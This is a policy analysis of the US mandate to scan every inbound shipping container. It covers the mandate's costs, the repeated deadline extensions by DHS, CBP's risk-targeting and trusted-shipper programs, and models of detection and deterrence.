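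Merrick and McLay (2010), in *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, offer a starting point for estimating the probability of an attack. They assumed a one-in-ten chance that someone would try to smuggle radioactive material into the country in a container within ten years, and even odds of an attack if the material got through. Together these come to about 0.5 percent a year. If an attack caused a loss of $1 trillion, removing that risk would be worth $5 billion a year, more than Option 1 costs. If the loss were $58 billion, it would be worth $290 million a year, about a tenth of the cost.

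The first of those results is too favorable to scanning. Merrick and McLay's probability was for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, and they expected about $40 billion of damage. Terrorists would find a nuclear weapon much harder to get, so the trillion-dollar loss should have a lower probability. However, a government may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe it could not easily recover from.

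Merrick and McLay asked whether radiation scanning alone was worth its cost. They assumed $6 for each scan and $600 for each inspection after an alarm, including the delay to the cargo. Without scanning, the expected loss from an attack was $10 per container. An alarm raised it only to about $320, because almost all alarms come from harmless goods. That is less than the cost of an inspection, so on expected cost alone, CBP would do better to ignore the alarms and would have no reason to buy the detectors.

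This conclusion is sensitive to the assumed chance of a smuggling attempt. If that chance were three in ten instead of one in ten, which is well within the range Merrick and McLay considered, scanning every container and inspecting after every alarm would roughly break even. The basic calculation also leaves out any deterrent effect.

Reducing the probability of an attack by more would probably require a more expensive test. In *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, Wein, Wilkins and colleagues modeled the whole chain of checks under limits on budget and congestion. They concluded that better security would require officers to open any container that the imaging machine could not penetrate. Opening those containers would add to the cost of scanning every container.

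### Who would pay

When CBO examined the bill in February 2007, it assumed that foreign ports would install and maintain the scanners to keep trading with the United States, but they mostly did not. By June 2009 the US government had spent nearly $100 million on the trials, $53 million from DHS and $43 million from the Department of Energy. Salalah was the most expensive port at $18.5 million, although it never started scanning. Puerto Cortés, which scanned more US-bound containers than any other port in the trials, cost only $5.4 million, presumably in part because Honduras had bought its own imaging machine.

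Officials from Europe, Asia and the Middle East told GAO that the scanning was for America's benefit and that they were unwilling to pay for it. Hong Kong's customs service had already assigned 18 officers to the trial, and a terminal operator there had spent about $260,000 on a control room and computer systems. European customs officials said that full scanning would probably force several large ports to redesign their terminals, at substantial cost to the companies that use them.

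The terminal operators made the most practical offer. In January 2009 four of the largest, APM Terminals, PSA International, Hutchison Port Holdings and DP World, formed a group to study the mandate. If host governments did not want to do the scanning, the companies would buy and run scanners at their truck gates and recover the cost through a fee on terminal users. The US government would pay at ports with too little traffic to cover the cost, supply the staff to review images, and buy and run the equipment for closer inspections. The group's representative said the scanners could be in place in about 18 months. The offer did not cover transshipped containers.

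CBP officials turned the idea down, arguing that terminal operators make money by moving containers quickly and might not check the scans properly. The conflict of interest is real, since the operators would have helped to resolve alarms. But American staff would have reviewed the images, as they already did remotely for Qasim, so CBP would not have had to take the companies' word for what the images showed. Bakshi and colleagues, who also expected terminal operators to run the scanners, suggested using outside auditors. The officials also objected that the operators' ports did not match the places where CBP most wanted to scan.

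The US government could also have paid for everything itself. CBO calculated that CBP's total budget would have to grow by 17 to 25 percent under Option 1, unless the agency cut other work or charged shippers a fee. Importers would probably pass at least part of such a fee on to their customers, so American consumers could pay for much of the scanning even if foreign ports billed for it first.

The cost would rise again if other countries demanded the same treatment for American exports. Officials in Honduras and at the European Commission told GAO they might. The Commission did not think scanning would improve security, but said it would be hard not to ask for reciprocity if its member states were scanning containers for the benefit of the United States. CBO estimated that reciprocity would raise the ten-year total to $37–63 billion for Option 1 and $27–53 billion for Option 2.

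In both cases this adds $15 billion to $31 billion for scanning exports, about four times CBO's estimate for imaging every import at US ports. CBP does not routinely scan exports and would have to start almost from scratch, which explains some of the gap but perhaps not all of it. The high figure for exports is also a reason for caution about Option 1, because working at hundreds of foreign ports may not account for the whole difference between its cost and the cost of imaging imports at home.

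A demand from only a few countries might trigger most of this expense. CBP and port officials told GAO that they would have difficulty telling where an outbound container was going, so CBP might have to scan all of them. CBP would need more staff and more space on crowded docks, and its officials warned that the work could reduce its checks of incoming containers.

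## Why was the deadline extended instead of met or repealed?

The 2007 law let DHS postpone the rule for as long as scanning remained difficult, so the department never had to find the money for full scanning. It extended the deadline by two years in 2012, 2014 and 2016. By then DHS and many members of Congress considered the rule unworkable, but repealing it would have taken a vote in both chambers, while postponing it took only a letter from the Secretary of Homeland Security.

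### Any two of six conditions

The Secretary can extend the deadline for "a port or ports" and renew the extension every two years, with no limit on the number of renewals. To do so, the Secretary must certify to Congress that at least two of the six conditions in the U.S. Code exist. The table lists the conditions and marks which ones DHS planned to use in 2009 and which it cited in its first two extensions.

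| Condition | Planned in 2009 | Cited in 2012 | Cited in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning systems are not available to buy and install | no | no | no |
| Their false alarm rate is too high for use in the supply chain | no | no | no |
| Ports overseas cannot buy, deploy or operate them, for example for lack of space | no | yes | yes |
| They cannot work with existing systems | no | no | no |
| Using them would significantly affect trade capacity and the flow of cargo | yes | yes | yes |
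| They do not adequately alert trained staff to suspicious cargo automatically | yes | no | no |

An extension takes effect 60 days after the Secretary sends Congress a report. The report must state which container traffic the extension covers, give evidence that the conditions for an extension are met, and explain what DHS is doing to start scanning as early as possible. A year later, the Secretary must tell Congress whether to expect a renewal. Congress doesn't vote on the extension, and the clause doesn't require anyone to check the evidence.

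The test is also easier to pass than "two of six" suggests, because the conditions overlap. Without an automatic alert, officers have to study every image, and at a busy port the trucks or the images pile up. One technical shortcoming can therefore satisfy both the condition on alerts and the one on harm to trade. The clause also doesn't define "significant" harm.

### One extension for every port

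CBP first considered granting extensions port by port. Its officials told GAO that they would have to survey each port for about two weeks and then write the report to Congress. GAO counted 611 ports, so the surveys alone would have taken one team more than 23 years, but ten teams starting in the autumn of 2009 could have finished before the deadline.

Port-by-port extensions would also have unfairly penalized the ports that complied. If one port bought scanners and a neighboring port got an extension, the neighbor would have lower costs, and shippers might prefer it because they expected fewer delays there. International organizations raised this objection with GAO, as did Industrial Economics, a firm CBP had hired to study the mandate's economic effects.

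In September 2009, DHS officials told GAO that they did not need site visits because at least two conditions, harm to trade and the lack of an automatic alert, could apply to all ports at once. This reasoning is sound for the alert, which depends on the machine rather than the port. It is weaker for harm to trade, because Southampton had just run its trial without noticeable delays, while Singapore expected serious ones.

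A blanket extension treated all ports equally, but it also removed any reason for a port to buy scanners. Napolitano, the responsible official, told a Senate committee in late 2009 that she would delay the deadline until 2014, so terminal operators could expect not to need scanners by the original date.

The mandate's sponsors objected to the lack of detail. SupplyChainBrain's *Congressmen Set Aug. 17 Date for DHS to Spell Out Barriers* (2010) reported that Edward Markey, Jerrold Nadler and Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Napolitano that summer. They gave her until August 17 to list the barriers at each port and until September 30 to produce a schedule for carrying out the law. The request was reasonable, because a list by port would have distinguished the ports where scanning was impractical from those where nobody had tried it.

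### The extensions of 2012, 2014 and 2016

Napolitano sent the first extension to Congress on May 2, 2012, 60 days before the deadline. According to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*, she wrote that scanning would do significant harm to trade and cargo traffic, and that foreign ports lacked the space and layout to route containers through scanners efficiently. FreightWaves did not list the missing automatic alert, which DHS had planned to cite in 2009, among her reasons.

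Lack of space is an odd basis for a blanket extension because the problem varies so much from port to port. DHS pointed mainly to transshipped containers. That argument is strong at Singapore or Salalah but much weaker at a port where trucks deliver nearly everything, and Qasim was already scanning its containers.

Jeh Johnson, who succeeded Napolitano, extended the deadline again in May 2014. Napolitano had said that DHS was still looking for practical technology, but Johnson wrote to Tom Carper, chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, that full compliance, even in the long term, was "highly improbable, hugely expensive" and not the best use of taxpayers' money. SecurityInfoWatch's *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended* reported that he cited harm to trade and the inability of foreign ports to buy, deploy or operate scanning systems.

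Johnson was delaying a rule that he didn't expect DHS ever to carry out. The clause allows this because an extension depends only on whether the conditions exist now. But the clause also requires DHS to explain how it will start scanning as early as possible, which is hard to reconcile with his view that DHS would probably never carry out the rule. Johnson instead told his staff to make a "better, good-faith" effort to meet the law's underlying aims by scanning more containers abroad, especially high-risk ones, and improving the software that picks containers for inspection.

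The third extension, in spring 2016, moved the deadline to 2018. In July 2016, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it’s time to inspect all inbound*, CBP began scanning all US-bound containers at a second foreign port, Aqaba in Jordan. Port Qasim in Pakistan had sent 65,000 containers to the United States in 2015. CBP required full scanning only where there were few containers, an extremely high threat, a willing government and room for the equipment.

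This policy goes back to April 2009, when Napolitano chose among three options for the program. The most ambitious was to scan at the 70 ports that shipped more than 90 percent of US-bound containers, which CBP roughly estimated would cost DHS $1.6 billion to set up. Another was to ask Congress to repeal the mandate. She chose the third, which was to scan every container at a limited number of ports. CBP would select these ports by known smuggling routes, terrorist activity, traffic and nearness to nuclear material, so full scanning became a tool of risk targeting. GAO could not establish whether DHS meant this as a first step toward the mandate or a replacement for it.

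For unscanned containers to keep entering lawfully, DHS would have had to extend the deadline again in 2018, 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026. A limited search found no certification or news report of an extension for any of those years, but it did not cover the files of DHS or the committees that receive the certifications. Unscanned containers kept arriving, so DHS either renewed the extension each time or let the rule take effect without enforcing it.

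### Why repeal did not follow

Congress had conceded within about two years that scanning every container was impractical. The negotiators' report on DHS's budget for fiscal 2010, which FreightWaves quoted, said that "at least for now, a 100 percent scanning goal is not feasible", and that even a feasible program would cost too much and displace other work. Yet Congress left the mandate in place.

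By 2012, members of Congress had proposed at least two bills to weaken the mandate, but neither became law. One would have delayed the deadline by three years and required either imaging or radiation detection, but not both. This would have been cheaper but lost the benefit of pairing the two machines. The other would have ended the mandate once DHS certified that its existing programs were adequate.

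The second bill would have made DHS the judge of its own programs, but DHS lacked the evidence for an honest certification. More than a decade later, GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) found that DHS still had not fully assessed how well its approach to securing ships and cargo worked. The Coast Guard, which leads on maritime security, and its partners had not set measurable goals for that approach.

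The politics probably mattered more than the details of the bills. A vote for repeal would have been a recorded vote against scanning containers for nuclear bombs, which an opponent could have cited after any attack. An extension exposed no member of Congress to that risk. Supporters such as Joseph Lieberman and Michael McCaul had also pointed to the possibility of an extension in 2007, when they voted for a deadline they thought might be unrealistic.

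Party control does not explain the outcome well. Democrats, including the three sponsors who wrote to Napolitano, lost their House majority in the 2010 election. Republicans controlled both chambers from 2015 through 2018, while business groups were asking for repeal, and the mandate survived. This isn't conclusive, because Senate Democrats could have blocked a repeal bill, but it suggests that few people thought repeal was worth fighting for. The American Association of Port Authorities said in 2014 that only Congress could remove the requirement, and that DHS would more likely keep delaying it every two years than carry it out.

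Shippers came to want the mandate repealed because it affected them even though it was not enforced. While it remained law, DHS had to show Congress some activity, and companies had to worry about where that would lead. In June 2014, about 70 business organizations, including the National Retail Federation and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, thanked Johnson for the extension. DHS's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office then asked for ideas on scanning more cargo overseas and received about 30 responses. In 2016, more than 100 trade associations asked Johnson to recommend repeal. They complained that DHS was looking for "quick wins" without saying what it hoped to gain.

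Congress also continued to support the goal. In 2021, according to GAO, it passed a law requiring CBP to plan for scanning every vehicle and freight train entering at land crossings by 2027. *Senate Report 116-267* described the bill behind that law as "in this same spirit" as the 2006 port rule, although that rule requires scanning only for high-risk containers.

### The argument between defenders and opponents

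Organized foreign opposition began early. In May 2008, the European Parliament called on the United States to repeal the mandate. A month later, the members of the World Customs Organization unanimously endorsed a resolution warning of delays, congested ports and damage to world trade. Calvin Biesecker reported in the trade publication Defense Daily that a University of Le Havre study for the organization identified two main concerns: that scanning by 2012 would be difficult in practice, and that other countries might demand the same of American exports.

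Foreign customs officials also argued that scanning every container would make containers less safe by taking staff away from the high-risk ones. GAO found an example at one trial port, where the scanning program had made the host government less willing to help CBP find and open suspicious containers under an older agreement. This is better evidence than a prediction, though it comes from a single port.

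GAO saw a similar risk for the program in which importers tighten their own security in return for fewer inspections. If CBP scanned every container anyway, members would lose one of the main benefits of joining, and some might stop cooperating. Nadler's 2007 argument that no container is low-risk is a reason to scan members' containers anyway. Both points can be true, since the program may improve security on average without making any particular container safe.

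Officials disagreed about whether scanning was worth the money. Heinz Zourek, the European Union's senior customs official, said in 2012 that only governments with more money than they knew how to spend could afford sweeping inspections. At a Senate hearing in 2014, Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, said that $16 billion for equipment did not seem like much against an attack that might cost $1 trillion. His comparison leaves out how much scanning would reduce the probability of an attack.

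Coburn accepted that full scanning might not be viable but wanted something better than scanning 2 to 4 percent of containers. Kevin McAleenan, then CBP's acting deputy commissioner, answered that about 800 ports might be involved and that nobody had settled who would pay, who would be responsible and who would monitor the work. Congress had left these questions open in 2007. They explain why DHS could not carry out the law by itself, but they don't show that scanning more containers would be a mistake.

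By 2016 the argument had moved to technology. At a House hearing that July, Janice Hahn, a California Democrat whose district included port communities around Los Angeles and Long Beach, said that machines already existed that could scan every container without slowing trade. Todd Owen, a senior CBP official, replied that he had yet to see an X-ray system that could find anomalies automatically, and that it took time for an operator to look for them. He also said that CBP had only ten imaging machines for the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and could not inspect thousands of containers a day. At the four minutes per container recorded in the port trials, ten machines running nonstop could scan 3,600 a day, so staff, layout and working hours were probably as much of a limit as the number of machines.

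Hahn's best argument was that companies would not invest in new scanners while DHS kept telling them the mandate was impractical. DHS delayed the rule because suitable machines did not exist, but if Hahn was right, the delays were part of the reason companies had not built them. Thompson, by then the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the department's excuses "simply unacceptable".

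DHS could point out that it was paying for new technology. Its nuclear detection office had hired Passport Systems, a Boston-area company, to build a scanner at the city's Conley Terminal. The scanner was meant to detect nuclear material automatically, even behind shielding, by mapping the cargo's density and chemical elements. A scan took 30 to 40 seconds, but the driver had to get out of the truck first, so the machine could handle only about 20 containers an hour.

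At that rate, each of the two large terminals in Bakshi and colleagues' simulation would need at least 25 such machines to scan all its traffic. The company thought driverless vehicles could make scanning four or five times faster, reducing the number needed to between five and eight. It also said the machine would work faster if it looked only for nuclear material. Duncan Hunter, the California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on maritime transportation, urged DHS to limit the search this way because he expected it to spend a decade and billions of dollars on a system that could also find cocaine.

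### Do the conditions still hold in 2026?

At least two of the six conditions look hard to defend. Scanning systems are for sale, since several ports have installed them, and the port trials showed that they can work with existing systems.

The automatic alert is the condition most likely to have changed. Image-recognition software has improved greatly since Owen testified, so his statement is a poor guide to what is possible now. According to GAO, CBP staff were still reviewing scans for anomalies in early 2025, but that doesn't prove that software could not do the job. Whether it could depends on how many dangerous containers it would catch, and how many harmless ones it would flag, with ordinary cargo at a working port. The search that failed to find the later certifications found no such figures either.

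If the software were good enough, it would remove most of the work that made full scanning slow. Bakshi and colleagues' simulation assumed an alarm rate of 6 percent. If the software flagged that share of images for review, the daily review time would fall from 550 hours to 33.

False alarms could then become a problem. Even a 1 percent rate would leave somebody to check 330 harmless containers a day, usually in a country where American officers can't open them. The Congressional Research Service's *Transportation Security* (2021) described a similar problem at airports. New scanners for carry-on bags offered more automation than the older X-ray machines, but the Transportation Security Administration conceded that they would produce more false alarms, at least at first, and that it would need extra staff to clear them.

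In 2018 Congress ordered DHS to request proposals for new scanning technology. These requests could supply the missing figures, because DHS has to judge the proposals by measures that include false alarms, delays and supply chain effects. The first request was due by October 2019 and the next within five years of that, but it is unconfirmed whether DHS issued either one. Congress also made a trial of the technology optional and limited it to four American ports, so even a successful trial would show little about transshipment in Singapore.

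DHS could still certify lack of space and harm to trade more easily than the other conditions, at least for large transshipment ports. Even with better software, containers there would have to be moved from one ship to a scanner and then to another ship. Better software would make both conditions harder to certify for a port where nearly all containers arrive by truck and pass through a gate with room for a scanner. The law has always allowed DHS to extend the deadline for some ports and not others. Since 2009, however, DHS has had a practical reason to treat all ports alike, because any port that lost its extension would have to pay for scanning while its competitors did not.

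## How does risk targeting choose which containers to inspect?

While DHS postpones full scanning, CBP chooses which containers to inspect by risk, as subsection (a) of the same law requires. Software scores every shipment using data that companies send before loading, and officers use the score and their own research to decide what to scan or open. The method is cheap and quick, but it is much less clear how well it finds dangerous cargo, because CBP has never found a terrorist weapon in a container and has had to test the scores on other kinds of violations.

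### From the manifest to the dock

At least 24 hours before a US-bound container is loaded onto a ship, the shipping line must send CBP the manifest electronically. CBP introduced this rule in 2002 and at first relied mainly on the manifest to judge risk. Terrorism experts, traders and some of CBP's own inspectors told GAO in its 2004 audit that the manifest was among the least reliable or useful sources for this purpose.

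Since January 2009, the importer has also had to file ten items of data on the goods, their country of origin and the companies in the supply chain, generally 24 hours before loading. The shipping line adds two more: a stow plan, which gives the position of every container on the ship, and status messages, which record events such as loading and unloading. CBP calls this the "10+2" rule.

The stow plan works as a check on the manifest. If a container is on the plan but missing from the manifest, CBP doesn't know what is in it. Coast Guard staff at CBP's targeting center told GAO for its January 2025 report that they often find such containers. But the shipping line can send the plan up to 48 hours after the ship leaves its last foreign port, so this check may come too late to keep the container off the ship.

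All of this goes into the Automated Targeting System, which CBP has used since 1999. The system checks each shipment against a set of rules. Some rules flag specific entries that recent intelligence has made suspicious, and CBP can change these quickly. Others flag general warning signs, such as a missing address or a company that has broken US law before. Each rule has a weight, and a shipment's risk score is the sum of the weights of the rules it triggers. CBP keeps the weights secret, but as a made-up example, if a missing address added 10 points and a past violation added 40, a shipment with both would score 50. CBP then classes the shipment as low, medium or high risk.

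A score of this kind depends on the paperwork. Complete documents from an established importer will trigger few rules, whatever is in the container.

Officers start with the score but can also use their own judgment. CBP policy, as GAO described it in 2012, requires them to review the data on every medium-risk and high-risk shipment. They must hold high-risk shipments for examination unless further research resolves the concern. They search the web, business records and visa files, and sometimes find that a clerical error produced the score. They can also pick a low-risk shipment, for example because it resembles a recent seizure. Five of the six port units that GAO visited reviewed every shipment, whatever its score.

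If the furniture scores high, CBP tries to have it examined before it sails. It can do this at foreign ports in the Container Security Initiative, which CBP set up in January 2002. The program had 61 ports as of September 2024, and its ports accounted for 72 percent of US-bound cargo by volume in April 2022. According to GAO, in 2022 CBP officers worked on site at 36 ports, covered 14 more from neighboring posts, and covered the remaining 11, including Qasim and Aqaba, from the targeting center in Virginia.

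The officers first try to clear up any discrepancy in the shipping data. If that isn't enough, they ask the host country's customs service to scan the container, and to open it if the scan looks suspicious. If the host refuses, CBP can issue a "do not load" order, which bars the container from the ship, or let it sail and examine it in the United States.

Few shipments get this treatment. An undated notice from CSCB, a Canadian association of customs brokers, reports that officers in the program reviewed 10.8 million bills of lading (the documents that describe each shipment) and carried out 49,415 examinations with their host countries, or about one for every 220 bills.

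CBP keeps checking the data while the ship is at sea. If new intelligence suggests that someone has hidden a weapon in a container, the targeting center can search every US-bound shipment for a match. On arrival, all containers go through a radiation check, and officers image the ones they flagged. If the image shows something odd, they may send the container to an examination station, where staff unload it.

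### How many containers CBP images

GAO reported that CBP imaged 4.13 percent of the containers that arrived at US ports in fiscal 2011. CBO's 2016 estimate of 5 percent is less exact, and newer public figures are hard to find. About 13.4 million containers arrived in fiscal 2011, so CBP imaged roughly 550,000. With the 93 imaging machines CBP had at US ports in 2012, that is about 16 containers per machine per day. Scans took four minutes each in the port trials, so each machine would have run for a little over an hour a day. Machine time therefore probably did not limit the share of containers CBP imaged.

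CBP also sets a target for the share it inspects, so risk alone doesn't determine that share. It missed the target in fiscal 2008, partly because a rule change had put fewer shipments in the high-risk class and officers hadn't chosen enough others to make up the difference. The target for fiscal 2011 was 3.80 percent. All six units GAO visited also examined some containers regardless of risk, for example by scanning every seventh one off a ship. A separate CBP program selects shipments at random to check whether they comply with trade and security laws.

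### Fewer inspections for trusted companies

More than half of US imports by value involve companies that have joined the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), a voluntary program that CBP started in November 2001. It had almost 11,000 members in August 2025. Members agree to meet CBP's minimum security standards and to let CBP check that they do. The standards cover areas including container seals, locks, staff background checks and the choice of business partners. In return, members get fewer inspections and faster processing.

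Membership has three tiers. A company enters the first when CBP accepts its application. It reaches the second after CBP confirms its security practices, normally with a site visit within a year, and the third if those practices exceed the minimum requirements. GAO reported in January 2026 that CBP may lower the risk score of a member's shipments as the company moves up. The Automated Targeting System therefore uses a company's good security practices as evidence about what is in its containers.

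What a company gains from lighter inspection can be written as

(inspection rate for non-members − inspection rate for members) × cost of an inspection.

Under full scanning, every container would be scanned, so members would lose the benefit of fewer scans, as GAO warned in 2009. The incentive to join would shrink but probably not disappear. CBP could still open members' containers less often, and opening and unloading a container costs far more than driving it through a scanner. Members also get priority when ships unload, faster lanes at land borders, and similar treatment from some foreign customs services. CBP now images only about one container in twenty, so the saving on scans that members would lose cannot be very large for most companies.

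It is hard to tell whether members' cargo is safer. GAO found that 480 members were involved in about 2,200 security incidents, mostly smuggling, in fiscal years 2020 through 2024. That was about 1 percent of the roughly 215,000 incidents in the cargo supply chain, a small share for companies that account for half of all imports. But the comparison favors members, because express parcel carriers accounted for 81 percent of all incidents. Among shipping lines, which carry the containers, members were involved in 654 incidents, while CBP recorded about 10,700 for all lines. That is about 6 percent, if the two sets of records count incidents the same way.

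The deeper problem is that CBP inspects members less, so it has fewer chances to catch them. A company could have a clean record because it is careful or because CBP didn't inspect its shipments. The log that GAO analyzed also left out incidents that members reported themselves or that CBP's field offices identified.

CBP has limited means of checking so many companies. In July 2025 the program had 157 employees, or about one for every 70 members, and CBP fully rechecks each member only every four years. During the pandemic it made no in-person site visits from March 2020 to early April 2022, and GAO found that this had produced a backlog. Companies also do not always lose their status after an incident. CBP took no action against one member after an incident in 2021, and GAO found that the company was involved in dozens more before CBP suspended it two years later.

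### How well the scores pick out bad shipments

CBP tested the Automated Targeting System on shipments that it had examined between summer 2011 and spring 2012. It divided them by what the examination had found and then looked up the score each had received. GAO published the results in its October 2012 audit:

| What the examination found | Scored high risk | Scored medium or low risk |
|---|---|---|
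| A potential threat | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| No threat | 3.6% | 96.4% |

A high-risk score flagged 6.3 percent of bad shipments (its sensitivity, in the first row) and 3.6 percent of harmless ones (its false alarm rate, in the second). An uninformative score would flag both groups at the same rate, but this one flagged bad shipments 1.75 times as often, so it contained some information, though not much.

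Officers found every threat in the table, including those with low scores, because their own research, a routine check or random selection had led to an examination. The table therefore doesn't show that CBP misses 94 percent of threats. Most of the harmless shipments that CBP examined hadn't scored high either. The results suggest that high-risk scores accounted for only a small share of CBP's examinations.

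The table also can't include threats in shipments that nobody examined. CBP examines nearly all high-risk shipments but only a small fraction of the others, so most undiscovered threats probably have medium or low scores. If so, the true sensitivity is below 6.3 percent. The true false alarm rate should be lower too, because most shipments are harmless, never scored high and were never examined.

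Another weakness is the definition of a threat. A consulting firm working for CBP had no terrorist weapons to learn from, so it substituted shipments whose contents or handling seemed similar to those of a terrorist shipment. Nobody could check how close the resemblance was, so the rules' results on these substitutes might not predict whether they would catch a bomb.

CBP made little use of even these imperfect measures. Before it replaced the rules in early 2011, it considered five alternatives, but it compared them mainly by how many shipments each would flag and thus how much work each would create. It didn't measure the new version's accuracy until 18 months after introducing it. The previous version had shown a sensitivity of about 20 percent, which makes the change look like a serious mistake. CBP officials said the method of measurement had also changed, so the figures weren't comparable.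 If so, CBP could not tell whether the update had helped. DHS agreed to test future versions before adopting them and to set targets for both rates.

Earlier audits dealt more with procedure than with accuracy. GAO testified in 2004 that CBP's strategy was not entirely consistent with recognized modeling practices. Congress required the DHS inspector general to report on container targeting every year. In 2005 the inspector general urged CBP to use examination results to improve its rules. In 2006 the inspector general found that some officers lacked access to business records, and that it was unclear which officers should have security clearances. In 2010 the inspector general criticized CBP for not recording why it changed rules or how it had tested them. CBP acted on these points, sometimes slowly.

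By May 2007 CBP had also run about 26,000 mock shipments through the system. A test like this can show that the rules work as their designers intended, but not whether a real smuggler's shipment would trigger them.

The obvious way to test risk targeting is to compare how often officers find violations in containers chosen by risk and in containers chosen at random. In 2004 GAO told CBP to set up a program of random inspections that nobody could waive, partly to allow this comparison. The consulting firm then devised a measure of how much better or worse the targeting system did than random selection. As of August 2006, CBP still couldn't compare the results of its random and targeted examinations because it had no automated system for doing so. It introduced one in 2008. GAO judged the random sample statistically sound, but its 2012 audit did not include the results of any comparison, and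 its 2004 and 2006 reports on targeting are not public because they contain sensitive information. Targeting probably finds ordinary smuggling more often than random selection does, since officers can learn from past seizures, but there is no published hit rate to confirm this.

### Why targeted inspections cannot show how common violations are

People can easily misread results from containers that officers selected, as cargo-safety inspections show. In 2025, authorities in seven countries inspected 93,079 containers and other cargo units and found 9,645 (10.36 percent) deficient. The faults included wrong labels, bad packing and poorly secured loads. The Maritime Executive's *High Rate of Safety Deficiencies Found in Cargo Inspection Reports* summarized this as one in ten cargo shipments having safety issues, but Schuler (2026), in *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies*,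 warned that the figure was not a failure rate for containers in general.

The warning would hold even if every country had reported. Suppose two ports each handle 100,000 containers. At the first, 2,000 containers are faulty. Inspectors choose 5,000 with suspicious paperwork and find 500 faults, a hit rate of 10 percent. At the second, 10,000 are faulty. Inspectors choose 5,000 at random and also find about 500 faults. The hit rates are about the same, although faults are five times as common at the second port.

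More inspections of the same kind would not solve this. If the seven countries had drawn their 93,079 units at random from all the cargo they handled, the margin of error would be only about 0.2 percentage points. But when officers select containers by judgment, each container's chance of selection is unknown, and an analyst can't estimate the true rate from the hit rate without it.

Trends are unreliable for the same reason. The reported rate rose from 8.64 percent in 2017 to 11.39 percent in 2024. This may be because packing got worse, inspectors got better at choosing containers, or a different group of countries reported. Similarly, CBP's hit rate would rise if its targeting improved, even if smuggling stayed the same.

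CBP can use its random inspection program to estimate how common a violation is among all shipments, which it cannot do with targeted inspections. This works for frequent violations such as mislabeled goods, but CBP can learn almost nothing about nuclear weapons this way, because any sample of a practical size would contain none.

### Learning what scores low

The main criticism of risk targeting is that an adversary can study it. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss 2002), a paper for an MIT course, made this argument about a US system that compared airline passengers with a secret profile and picked out the closest matches for a more thorough search. A terrorist group would not need to know what was in the profile. It could send members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, see which of them security staff left alone, and choose one of those for the attack.

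They compared this with random selection in a simple model. The airport can search 8 percent of passengers thoroughly. A thorough search catches an armed terrorist 75 percent of the time, and the standard check catches one 25 percent of the time. The chance of catching the terrorist is therefore

25% + 50% × (probability of a thorough search).

If the airport chooses all 8 percent at random, it catches 29 percent of terrorists. If it chooses 6 percent by profile and 2 percent at random, terrorists who are certain to escape the profile can be chosen only as part of the random 2 percent, and the airport catches 26 percent of them.

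The group needs only a few test flights to learn this. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of profile accuracy and number of test flights. After about four flights without a thorough search, profiling did worse than random selection, and after six the profile was useless. The profile's accuracy hardly affected the result, but they had to guess how scores were distributed because the real figures were secret.

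Chakrabarti and Strauss are right, within their model, that profiling is worse than random selection, but the loss is only three percentage points. The possible gain is much larger, because if the profile flagged half of the terrorists who had not tested it, the airport would catch about 51 percent of them. Whether to use a profile therefore depends on how many attackers test it. Chakrabarti and Strauss thought that serious ones would, and cited a report that the September 11 hijackers had taken practice flights.

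The argument applies to containers, with some differences. Shipping a container costs more than flying a passenger, but a company that trades in real goods can sell the contents of a test shipment and lose nothing. An importer will notice if customs unloads its container, but may not notice a scan that takes a few minutes while the container waits for days at a terminal. Seeing no sign of an inspection is therefore less informative for an importer than for an air traveler. CBP can also change individual rules quickly, whereas Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that the airline profile stayed the same for long periods. Larger changes to CBP's rules are slow. The importers' ten items of data became available in 2009, but CBP did not fully include them in its scoring until 2011.

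An adversary could avoid much of the testing by using a company that CBP already trusts. Nadler made this point with his example of a reliable shipper whose truck driver stops for lunch, and the lower risk scores given to CTPAT members make the problem more serious. One member stayed in the program through dozens of incidents, which shows that a company can keep its trusted status despite good evidence against it.

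The usual response is to select some containers at random and keep the rules secret. Random selection is the stronger of the two measures because testing can't reveal which container will be selected next, and a trusted company has the same chance of selection as an unknown one. The protection is limited by the share of containers selected. If CBP examined 1 percent at random, a smuggler with a single container would have a 99 percent chance of escaping that check. Scanning every seventh container is regular rather than random, so somebody who can see or influence the order of unloading might predict which containers will be scanned.

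Random selection also works only if nobody is exempt. CSCB reported that CBP had excused CTPAT members in the top two tiers from certain compliance examinations and was working to excuse them from imaging. If those exemptions cover random checks, they remove that safeguard at the companies an adversary would most like to use.

Secrecy helps less, because people who send test shipments can observe what customs does without seeing the rules. Withholding the weights still makes sense, since publishing them would spare an adversary the testing. Chakrabarti and Strauss recommended hiding the selection itself, so that passengers could not tell whether the system had flagged them. They thought this would be easy for checked luggage, which security staff examine out of sight, and it should also be easy for containers that customs scans but does not open.

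Their preferred remedy was to improve the check that everyone goes through. In their model, raising the standard check's chance of catching a terrorist from 25 to 40 percent increases the overall chance under random selection from 29 to about 43 percent, and an attacker cannot reduce that gain by testing the system first. A universal check is also harder to study, because an attacker must send a weapon through to find out whether the check detects it.

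## Does scanning everything catch or deter more than targeting or random checks?

Scanning every container catches more than scanning a sample, as long as the test is equally good and someone follows up on the alarms. A random 5 percent check is one-twentieth as likely as a full check to find a single hidden weapon, and risk targeting narrows that gap only if the dangerous container looks suspicious. Deterrence is harder to assess. Published models suggest that the United States might have to inspect anywhere from about a quarter of containers to all of them to deter an attack, depending mainly on how much retaliation the attacker expects.

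### One bad container, or many

Suppose customs selects a share f of containers at random and applies a test with sensitivity s. It catches a single bad container only if it selects that container and the test then flags it, so the probability of a catch is

f × s.

If a container holding contraband has a 5 percent chance of being scanned (f) and the scanner has an 80 percent chance of detecting the contraband (s, an assumed figure), the chance of catching it is 4 percent. If customs scans every container with the same machine, the chance is 80 percent. The ratio is always 1/f, or 20 in this case, however good the machine is.

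Testing every container can catch more weapons than testing a few, even if the test is much less accurate. A perfect test applied to a random 5 percent of containers has a 5 percent chance of catching a weapon. A test applied to every container does better if it detects more than 5 percent of weapons.

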